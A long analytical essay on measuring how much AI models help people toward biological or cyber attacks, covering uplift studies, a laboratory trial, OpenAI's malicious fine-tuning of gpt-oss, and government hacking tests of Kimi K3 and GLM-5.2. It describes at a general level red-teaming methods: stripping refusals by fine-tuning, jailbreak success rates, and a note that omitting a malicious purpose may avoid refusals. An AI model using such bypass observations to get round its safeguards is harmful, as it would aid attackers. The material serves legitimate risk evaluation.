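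Many policy arguments relied on evidence of this kind. 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in a 2023 policy paper about open models and found that many led back to one earlier exercise, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. That exercise had no comparison group using only the internet either. Commenters replied that the policy paper hadn't called for a ban on existing models, only for developers to assess a model's risks and withhold it if those risks outweighed its benefits.

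Gopal and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that a model brings it together and explains it to non-experts, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". 1a3orn replied that in a world without search engines, somebody could have written the same paragraph about Google. That doesn't settle the matter, since a technology can make an attack easier even if an earlier one did too. But researchers can measure ease, as time saved or as more people succeeding. An internet-only group would have tested whether the model made the task easier, as Gopal and colleagues argued.

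A co-author who posts on the LessWrong forum as "a g" conceded that the paper didn't really answer whether open models were worse than internet search. The organisers had trained the modified model further on published virology papers, and critics said that any danger might therefore come from those papers rather than from Llama 2. A revised version of the paper stated that this training had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn complained that the revision offered no experiment to support that claim, while "a g" said the team had been able to assess the training's effect.

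An employee of SecureBio, where several of the authors worked, wanted the team to add a control group. In a comment on *Propaganda or Science*, the employee also pointed out that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to share. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed based on secret information need to be above reproach in how they reason from the information that isn't secret. A control group would ease this problem, because researchers can publish how much better one group did than another without publishing what either group found.

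### Two controlled studies from 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study that included a control group with internet access but no model. The models tested are long out of date, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest. They still show that a control group can change the conclusion a great deal, although a small one can rule out little.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran RAND's study. Teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. That made 12 teams. Members could spend up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, far longer than the hackathon allowed. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then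 scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The study combined the scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because a plan is bad if the attacker has an excellent pathogen but no way to use it.

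The teams with a model didn't produce statistically significantly better plans. According to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, they scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 64% of the time. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1.1 points worse to 0.7 points better.

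The study had little statistical power, so it would probably have missed any effect that wasn't very large. Only four of the 12 teams worked without a model, and a comparison of four teams with eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least 1.7 times the standard deviation, the typical spread in scores between teams. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams' members probably mattered more than access to a model. A study of 12 teams can't establish the bolder conclusion that Walsh (2024) quotes from the RAND publications, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

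RAND ran three extra teams with less relevant expertise. One was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. AI CERTs reports that this team got the highest score in the study. One team's result is weak evidence, but it suggests that skill in using a model may matter more than access to one.

RAND gave its teams guidance on jailbreaking, so the models apparently still had their safeguards, and refusals may have made them less helpful. A study meant to inform a decision about open weights should remove the refusals before testing the models.

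OpenAI tested more people on smaller tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, while completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

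With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. That is much more sensitive than RAND's study, but still not sensitive enough to find a modest effect. The biologists' larger gain is the reverse of what people fear most, which is that a model will turn complete novices into experts. The difference could easily be chance, or people may need to know some biology before they can make good use of a model's answers.

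Both studies ended with a written plan or answer, so neither could address 1a3orn's point about what stops people from making weapons.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

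Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together these resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. To keep the study safe, the researchers used unrelated, non-pathogenic materials. They gave participants the goal of each task but no instructions, and nobody could ask another person for help. Participants also had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

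The trial had two safeguards that the hackathon lacked. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't choose the most striking result afterwards. That outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples also didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
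|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks, estimate from a statistical model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, estimate from a statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with a language model than without one. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where participants who had them succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended regularly (80% with a model, 63% without).

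People with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. The models may have helped people make progress without helping many more of them finish in eight weeks. With more time, more of them might have finished.

### Why the trial rules out neither no effect nor a large one

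Only nine people completed all three core tasks. If two more members of the model group had done so, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. Because so few people succeeded, the interval in the first row of the table is wide enough to be compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. These forecasts were wrong about both how hard the tasks were and how much the models would help. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the low success rate observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from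 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pooled results from all five tasks. The model accounts for differences in skill between people and treats the effects on different tasks as related, so each task's results inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

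That interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, which would mean that models double a novice's chance of success. It would therefore be too definite to report either no uplift, based on the main result alone, or an uplift of 42%, based on the pooled estimate alone. The pooled estimate also deserves somewhat less trust than a planned one, because the researchers turned to it after the main comparison proved uninformative. However, other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

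The two ends of the interval would have very different consequences in practice. In the earlier invented example, 200 people a year attempt an attack and 1% of them succeed without AI. If the ratio for a typical task applied to a whole attack, models would reduce successful attacks by about 0.5 a year at the lower end of the interval, but increase them by 0.8 at the central estimate and 3.2 at the upper end. The trial can't establish which of these is closest, though the central figure is the best guess.

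We also can't calculate the effect on several tasks by multiplying the ratio for one. If models made success 1.42 times as likely at each of the three core tasks independently, they would make completing all three 2.9 times as likely. The estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, and 2.9 is above the upper end of its interval. The gains don't simply multiply because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, and models help with some tasks more than others.

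The trial gives evidence against the largest claims about mid-2025 models. An average gain of more than 2.6 times per task is unlikely for people like these working for eight weeks. In testimony quoted by 1a3orn, Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that in two to three years there would be a "substantial risk" of AI filling in all the missing steps in making biological weapons if developers took no precautions. Two years later, models evidently weren't filling in all the steps for most novices, even with harmless materials. This suggests that the danger had not arrived by the early end of his range, though it doesn't refute a warning about risk.

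### Safeguards and the comparison with open models

The models in the trial ran without safety filters, so in that respect they resembled downloaded weights more than a commercial chatbot. Any trained refusals probably made little difference, because growing ordinary cells and assembling harmless DNA are routine laboratory work and should be much less likely to trigger refusals than questions about a dangerous pathogen. The low success rates therefore probably reflect what novices could do with the models' help, rather than refusals.

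All the models were closed, however, and the comparison group had only the internet. The trial therefore estimates how much AI in general helped novices in mid-2025. To show what one more open release would add, it would have needed a third group using the best existing open-weight model with its refusals removed, and probably many more participants.

### Why results on screen and at the bench differ

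Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, as Hong and colleagues point out, but access to the models barely changed the number of novices who finished. One reason is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then carry out the work by hand. The hackathon's organisers, who already knew what the answers should look like, found that the modified Llama 2 could supply every missing item when they questioned it themselves.

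Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, although judging the health of cells is partly visual.

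The RAND paper on poliovirus guidance warns that a false sense of security may come from the kind of reasoning that treats hands-on skill as the barrier and assumes no chatbot can remove it. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

The trial partly supports that warning. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. Part of the difficulty with the DNA task arose at the computer, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who had the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same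 rate.

Better models and specialised software can reduce mistakes like these. Hong and colleagues mention a newer biology tool that makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences. If wrong answers held novices back more than poor manual skills did, the trial's result could soon be out of date. The trial can't separate the effects of these two problems, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to pass some before they could try others.

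Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. At the hackathon, all but one of the participants said that the modified Llama 2 was much more helpful than the ordinary one, but they had used it for three hours at most. A short demonstration may give people a higher opinion of a model than they would have after two months of working with it.

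Other laboratory studies are too small to settle this. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, begun in July 2024, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard experimental tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier public laboratory studies were rare, and were short or had no more than ten participants. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be statistically significant.

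An average can also hide large differences between people. Models might do nothing for most novices but greatly help a few who are unusually good at using them, as RAND's highest-scoring team perhaps was. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the risk depends on whom these tools help the most. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more and found none, but growing cells was the only task with enough successes for them to check.

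### What a null result means for weights that stay public

A trial tests the models available at one time, with the tools and habits people have then, and those tools and habits will change. In the Transformer article, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects people to send biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised biological software and explain the results in plain language. Users may also get better at questioning models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when people connect models to further tools. A model that gave novices little help in 2025 could therefore give them more in 2028, even if nobody changes its weights.

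On the other hand, if better open-weight models are available in 2028, an attacker will probably use one of those, and the model from 2025 will add little to the risk, however much its tools have improved. A null result therefore supports releasing the tested model more than it supports releasing its successors. This reasoning fails if developers or governments later stop the release of more capable models, because the last one released would remain the best available to download, and every improvement in tools would add to what it could do.

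Trials also take longer than release decisions. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, some open-weight models may have caught up with the tested ones. A developer that waited for a similar trial of its own model would delay the release by at least half a year, which few would do voluntarily.

Developers of closed models can respond to uncertainty more easily. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. These companies can relax or strengthen those safeguards when a better trial comes out, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't recall them.

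For that reason, the upper end of an interval should count for more in a decision about open weights than in one about a closed service. How much more depends on the harm at stake. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates, with great uncertainty, that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The estimate is high because the post compares this with a world where no such open models exist and closed ones are well protected.

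The post puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the higher total requires a larger increase or a deadlier pandemic. Either figure would be very large, and both depend on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack, which no uplift trial measures. But with so many lives at stake, a doubling of novices' success would matter, and the 2025 trial had little chance of detecting one.

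When medical researchers want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, they normally decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept, and the trial succeeds only if the whole interval stays below that limit. A trial of an open-weight model could set a similar limit on uplift. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the 2025 trial would have failed, because its interval reaches 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without a model and the model made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. That would be expensive, but with fewer people a regulator would have to accept a higher limit or a greater chance of rejecting a harmless model.

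## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Before the release, its researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two, to perform as well as possible on tasks relevant to biological threats and cyberattacks. They then compared its test scores with those of human experts and other models, rather than running a trial with novices. They did not release the altered versions.

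OpenAI's paper on the work, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticises estimating an open-weight model's risks from how often it refuses unsafe requests. Such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can alter. OpenAI confirmed this on its own model, where further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving general ability. Two months later, NBC News got the gpt-oss models to answer 97.2% of its harmful requests, which confirmed what OpenAI had already assumed.

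*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

### A simulated attacker with millions of dollars

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This assumption is sensible because an attacker who could build such a model would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

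The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The biology tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web. The cybersecurity tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a software flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The model attempted these in a coding environment where it could run commands and respond to the results.

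OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the weights, reports that the answer to both questions was no.

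The two answers could have differed. A model might be well below the High threshold but far more capable than any model people can already download, so releasing it would add a risk that the threshold doesn't measure. Or it might be above the threshold but no more capable than an existing open-weight model. In either case, the developer would have to decide which answer mattered more. OpenAI didn't have to make that decision because its two answers agreed.

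### Scores in biology

Most of the biology tests use harmless questions that stand in for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o3, its own closed model from spring 2025, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The four main tests gave these results for the fine-tuned model:

| Test | Expert score | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
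|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Above all three |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about creating a biological threat | 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |

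OpenAI reports in the model card that o3 led on Tacit Knowledge too. The paper and the card used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and that difference could easily erase a one-point lead.

The last row shows a safety gap like those in the Llama models. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on these questions because it refused them all, and afterwards it scored higher than the experts.

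SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also questioned the model by hand and tried it on longer design tasks. Overall, it found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from the browser. An attacker can get both fairly cheaply, since free software strips refusals and the published model can already browse. OpenAI did train its version to browse better, so a cheap copy would probably do somewhat worse. But OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, and if the expensive part of the training added little, many more people could get close to its worst case. A developer estimating marginal risk would then have to allow for more attempts.

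The scores did not rise further when OpenAI used more computing power on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer.

### Scores in cybersecurity

The security training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of these unaided. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, none did.

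Removing refusals could not help here, because gpt-oss had never refused these challenges. Browsing didn't help much either, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. None of the other methods OpenAI tried raised the scores by more than four percentage points.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and abandoned working approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, which may explain why narrow training in security added so little. We can therefore infer little about later models from this result, because a model that is better at long tasks could become much better at attacks without any malicious training.

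OpenAI also estimated what persistence could achieve. Unlike the earlier formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, OpenAI's allows for a model that keeps making the same mistakes:

chance of success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one try, and α measures how independent the tries are, with 1 meaning fully independent. If α is 0.5, 100 tries are equivalent to 10 independent ones, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of solving the challenge instead of near certainty.

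OpenAI fitted this formula to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for a well-funded attacker looking for flaws in a copy of public software, since nobody else would see the failures. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention. The low scores are therefore more reassuring about attacks on live systems than about the search for new flaws.

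### Why OpenAI put gpt-oss below "High"

OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below its High threshold because it generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. The training differences made it harder for gpt-oss to score below o3, because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss specifically for these dangerous tasks but had only removed o3's refusals in biology, without giving it the same specialised training.

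The argument depends more heavily on how capable o3 was and on what counts as High. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold. Nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, on July 17, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. "Below High" may therefore mean only slightly below, and a model just under a threshold can be nearly as dangerous as one just over it.

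Whether a model passes can also depend on which expert score it is compared with. On Tacit Knowledge, no model beat 80%, the score from combining the experts' most common answers, but every model beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among individual experts. OpenAI used the 80th percentile as its indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. Had it done the same for Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss would have passed. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI's paper describes the 54% expert score as the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the consensus score.

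Small samples make the comparison even less exact. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, and replacing one expert could have changed it. If the 52 questions that the experts and models answered are a random sample of the problems that come up in laboratories, a model that scores 35% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way.

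None of these tests measures whether a novice could make a biological threat, which is OpenAI's criterion for High capability. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, access to models that do well on written biology tests barely changed how many novices finished, so outscoring the experts on written tests would not have proved that gpt-oss was High. Falling short on two tests of finding mistakes is better evidence that it wasn't, because a novice whose experiment fails needs help finding what went wrong. But a model that is poor at diagnosing failures can still help a novice avoid many of them.

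### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level, with TroubleshootingBench the main exception.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, because it lacked the capacity to do so for every model. An attacker who did both could get better performance from those models than their scores suggest. The comparison therefore overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

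Releasing the gpt-oss models could add risk even if they score no higher than existing open models, if their smaller size lets far more people run them. A single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can run gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters. OpenAI acknowledges that ease of use could matter in this way and that it considered only the scores.

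The comparison models also changed during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio used as its open-weight baseline. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that these were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss in August therefore added less to what open-weight models could already do than it would have a few weeks earlier, though its own abilities hadn't changed.

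OpenAI was right to include the new models in its comparison, because an attacker could have downloaded them. But a developer whose model looks too risky can now wait for a competitor to release a similar one and then repeat the comparison, so small additions to risk can accumulate.

The comparison with o3 understates how much open weights would help an attacker who can't jailbreak o3. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public can't get, to represent the most a jailbreaker could achieve. That was suitable for the threshold, but it doesn't measure the added risk over the closed models the public can use. One outside recommendation was to count a closed model's refusals as failures and see how much an open-weight model could help with the tasks the closed model failed. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in questions. That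 is a fair reason, but it also means those questions can't show how much harm refusals prevent.

The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. But the tests support only a narrower claim about ability, because they can't show whether the release would lead more people to attempt an attack.

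### What outside reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR also read transcripts from a version of the closed model o4-mini that had gone through similar training. At that stage, METR could judge whether OpenAI was trying hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, but it had no results from gpt-oss itself.

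OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, related to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. It also excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed, and people who might help an attacker by accident. METR's example of accidental help is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Because the start-up would have no bad intentions, neither assumptions about a malicious actor's budget nor a refusal test would reveal the risk.

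METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. OpenAI made several changes in response:

- An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again.
- It gave gpt-oss extra training in finding mistakes in procedures, the skill that ProtocolQA measures.
- It reported refusals separately from failures of ability.
- It stated its assumptions about the attacker more clearly and showed how scores changed with more attempts.

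The review therefore led to changes that could move gpt-oss's scores in either direction. The additional training could only have raised its scores, but the correction to ProtocolQA lowered scores that had been too high.

OpenAI says that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It counts nine of METR's 17 among them, while METR counts only eight. One rejected proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. Of the four biology tests that OpenAI had used earlier, ProtocolQA was the only one on which o3 scored below the expert baseline. Keeping it gave OpenAI one more reason to rate models below High, though the new TroubleshootingBench has since provided another.

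METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI first said it reached such decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without seeing the thresholds, outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI set them before it had the results, so they have to take its first conclusion partly on trust. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds, or at least show them to reviewers before testing starts.

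METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR's discussion of these criteria originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one, but METR removed the reference at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI's description of the criteria changed after the results came in, which is one thing an outside review should help establish.

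### How close the test came to the worst case

OpenAI has written that tests of open weights should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The training methods it used on gpt-oss probably went further than nearly any attacker could, since few criminal groups have a leading AI company's software, staff and computing power.

A patient attacker could go further in other respects. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, and the one for security had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its models used basic tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. OpenAI also did not restore the hazardous biology documents it had filtered out before training gpt-oss. That may matter less than it seems, because o4-mini, which was trained without the same filtering, scored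 about the same on biology tests.

Because of these gaps, the study estimates what a well-funded attacker could have achieved in mid-2025 but does not establish an upper limit. Later tools and training can make that estimate outdated, as they can the results of the laboratory trial.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (October 2025) describes a version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, that a company trained within months of its release on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It generally matched or exceeded GPT-5 on the company's tests of combat, battlefield medicine and cyber operations, though the company wrote those tests itself and had a product to promote. The results show that people outside OpenAI can bring a small open-weight model up to the level of a much stronger closed one in a specialised field, but a good score on military tasks doesn't show that a model can carry out a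 cyberattack.

This may seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that security training barely helped. The reason may be that EdgeRunner's tests measure knowledge of military subjects, which a model can learn from documents, while OpenAI's challenges required long sequences of correct actions. If so, fine-tuning after release is more likely to add specialised knowledge than persistence or judgement. Developers would then have most reason to worry about areas where an attacker's main obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

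OpenAI could keep its estimate current by repeating the study every year with the newest tools and publishing the results. Other researchers can already do their own fine-tuning because they have the weights. Government bodies have also begun testing open-weight models from other developers, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. If a later test found that gpt-oss had reached High, nobody could recall the weights, but defenders would know what to prepare for and the next developer would know that the 2025 method had missed something.

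OpenAI writes that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. Its study could support the release of gpt-oss because the fine-tuned model did not reach that level, but the same test on a more capable model might give a developer a reason not to release it. To make later releases safe, OpenAI suggests developing models that resist harmful fine-tuning and improving society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

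## British and American government tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on their joint tests of how well the model could hack. Unlike OpenAI, which tested its own model, gpt-oss, these agencies had no stake in the release. They called their results preliminary and ran only a selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted.

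### Exploits and a simulated network

One test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then tries to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. This is similar to what an attacker does when they study a security update and then target people who haven't installed it.

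The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
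| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. UK AISI and CAISI round the first two scores to 32% and 24% in their text. The decimals and the US average come from the agencies' chart, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

ExploitBench awards points for up to 16 milestones on each flaw, so K3's score of 32.2% means that it reached about five on average, not that a third of its exploits worked. The leading US models reached about twelve. K3 never reached the most serious milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

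K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is also hard to interpret because, as TechInformed explains, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

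The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately included. If K3's true success rate is 10%, ten independent runs would give it a 65% chance of finishing at least once, close to the best closed model's success rate in a single run. But a company with working alarms would probably notice some of the failed attempts.

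### Closed models with their safeguards off

The agencies switched off system-level safeguards, such as filters, on the US models to measure the most those models could do. The versions on sale have these safeguards on, so the 76.2% measures the models' ability without them. A member of the public who asked for the same exploits might get much less.

This was a reasonable choice for finding out how far the best closed technology is ahead. For the question of what publishing K3's weights would add, other versions matter too:

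| Version tested | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Closed model, system safeguards off | What the developer, approved users or someone who stole the weights could do |
| Closed model as sold | What an ordinary customer could get without a jailbreak |
| Closed model as sold, attacked by skilled jailbreakers | What a determined attacker could get until the company intervened |
| Open-weight model as released | What someone could get from an unaltered download |
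| Open-weight model with refusals removed and further training | What a skilled attacker could get from the weights |

The agencies compared K3 as released to closed US models with their safeguards off. A comparison of an attacker's real options would use jailbroken closed models and an altered K3. Turning the safeguards on would probably lower the US models' scores, while removing K3's refusals and training it further would probably raise its score. The gap in usefulness to an attacker is therefore likely to be smaller than 44 points, and K3 could even be more useful if the closed models' safeguards hold.

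CAISI had used both settings in its earlier test of GLM-5.2, although not to answer this question. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, measured ability with the US models' system safeguards off, then tested refusals separately with them on. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many of a possible 300 messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

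However, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Its refusals seem to depend on what the user says the work is for, so an attacker who leaves out the purpose may not need a jailbreak.

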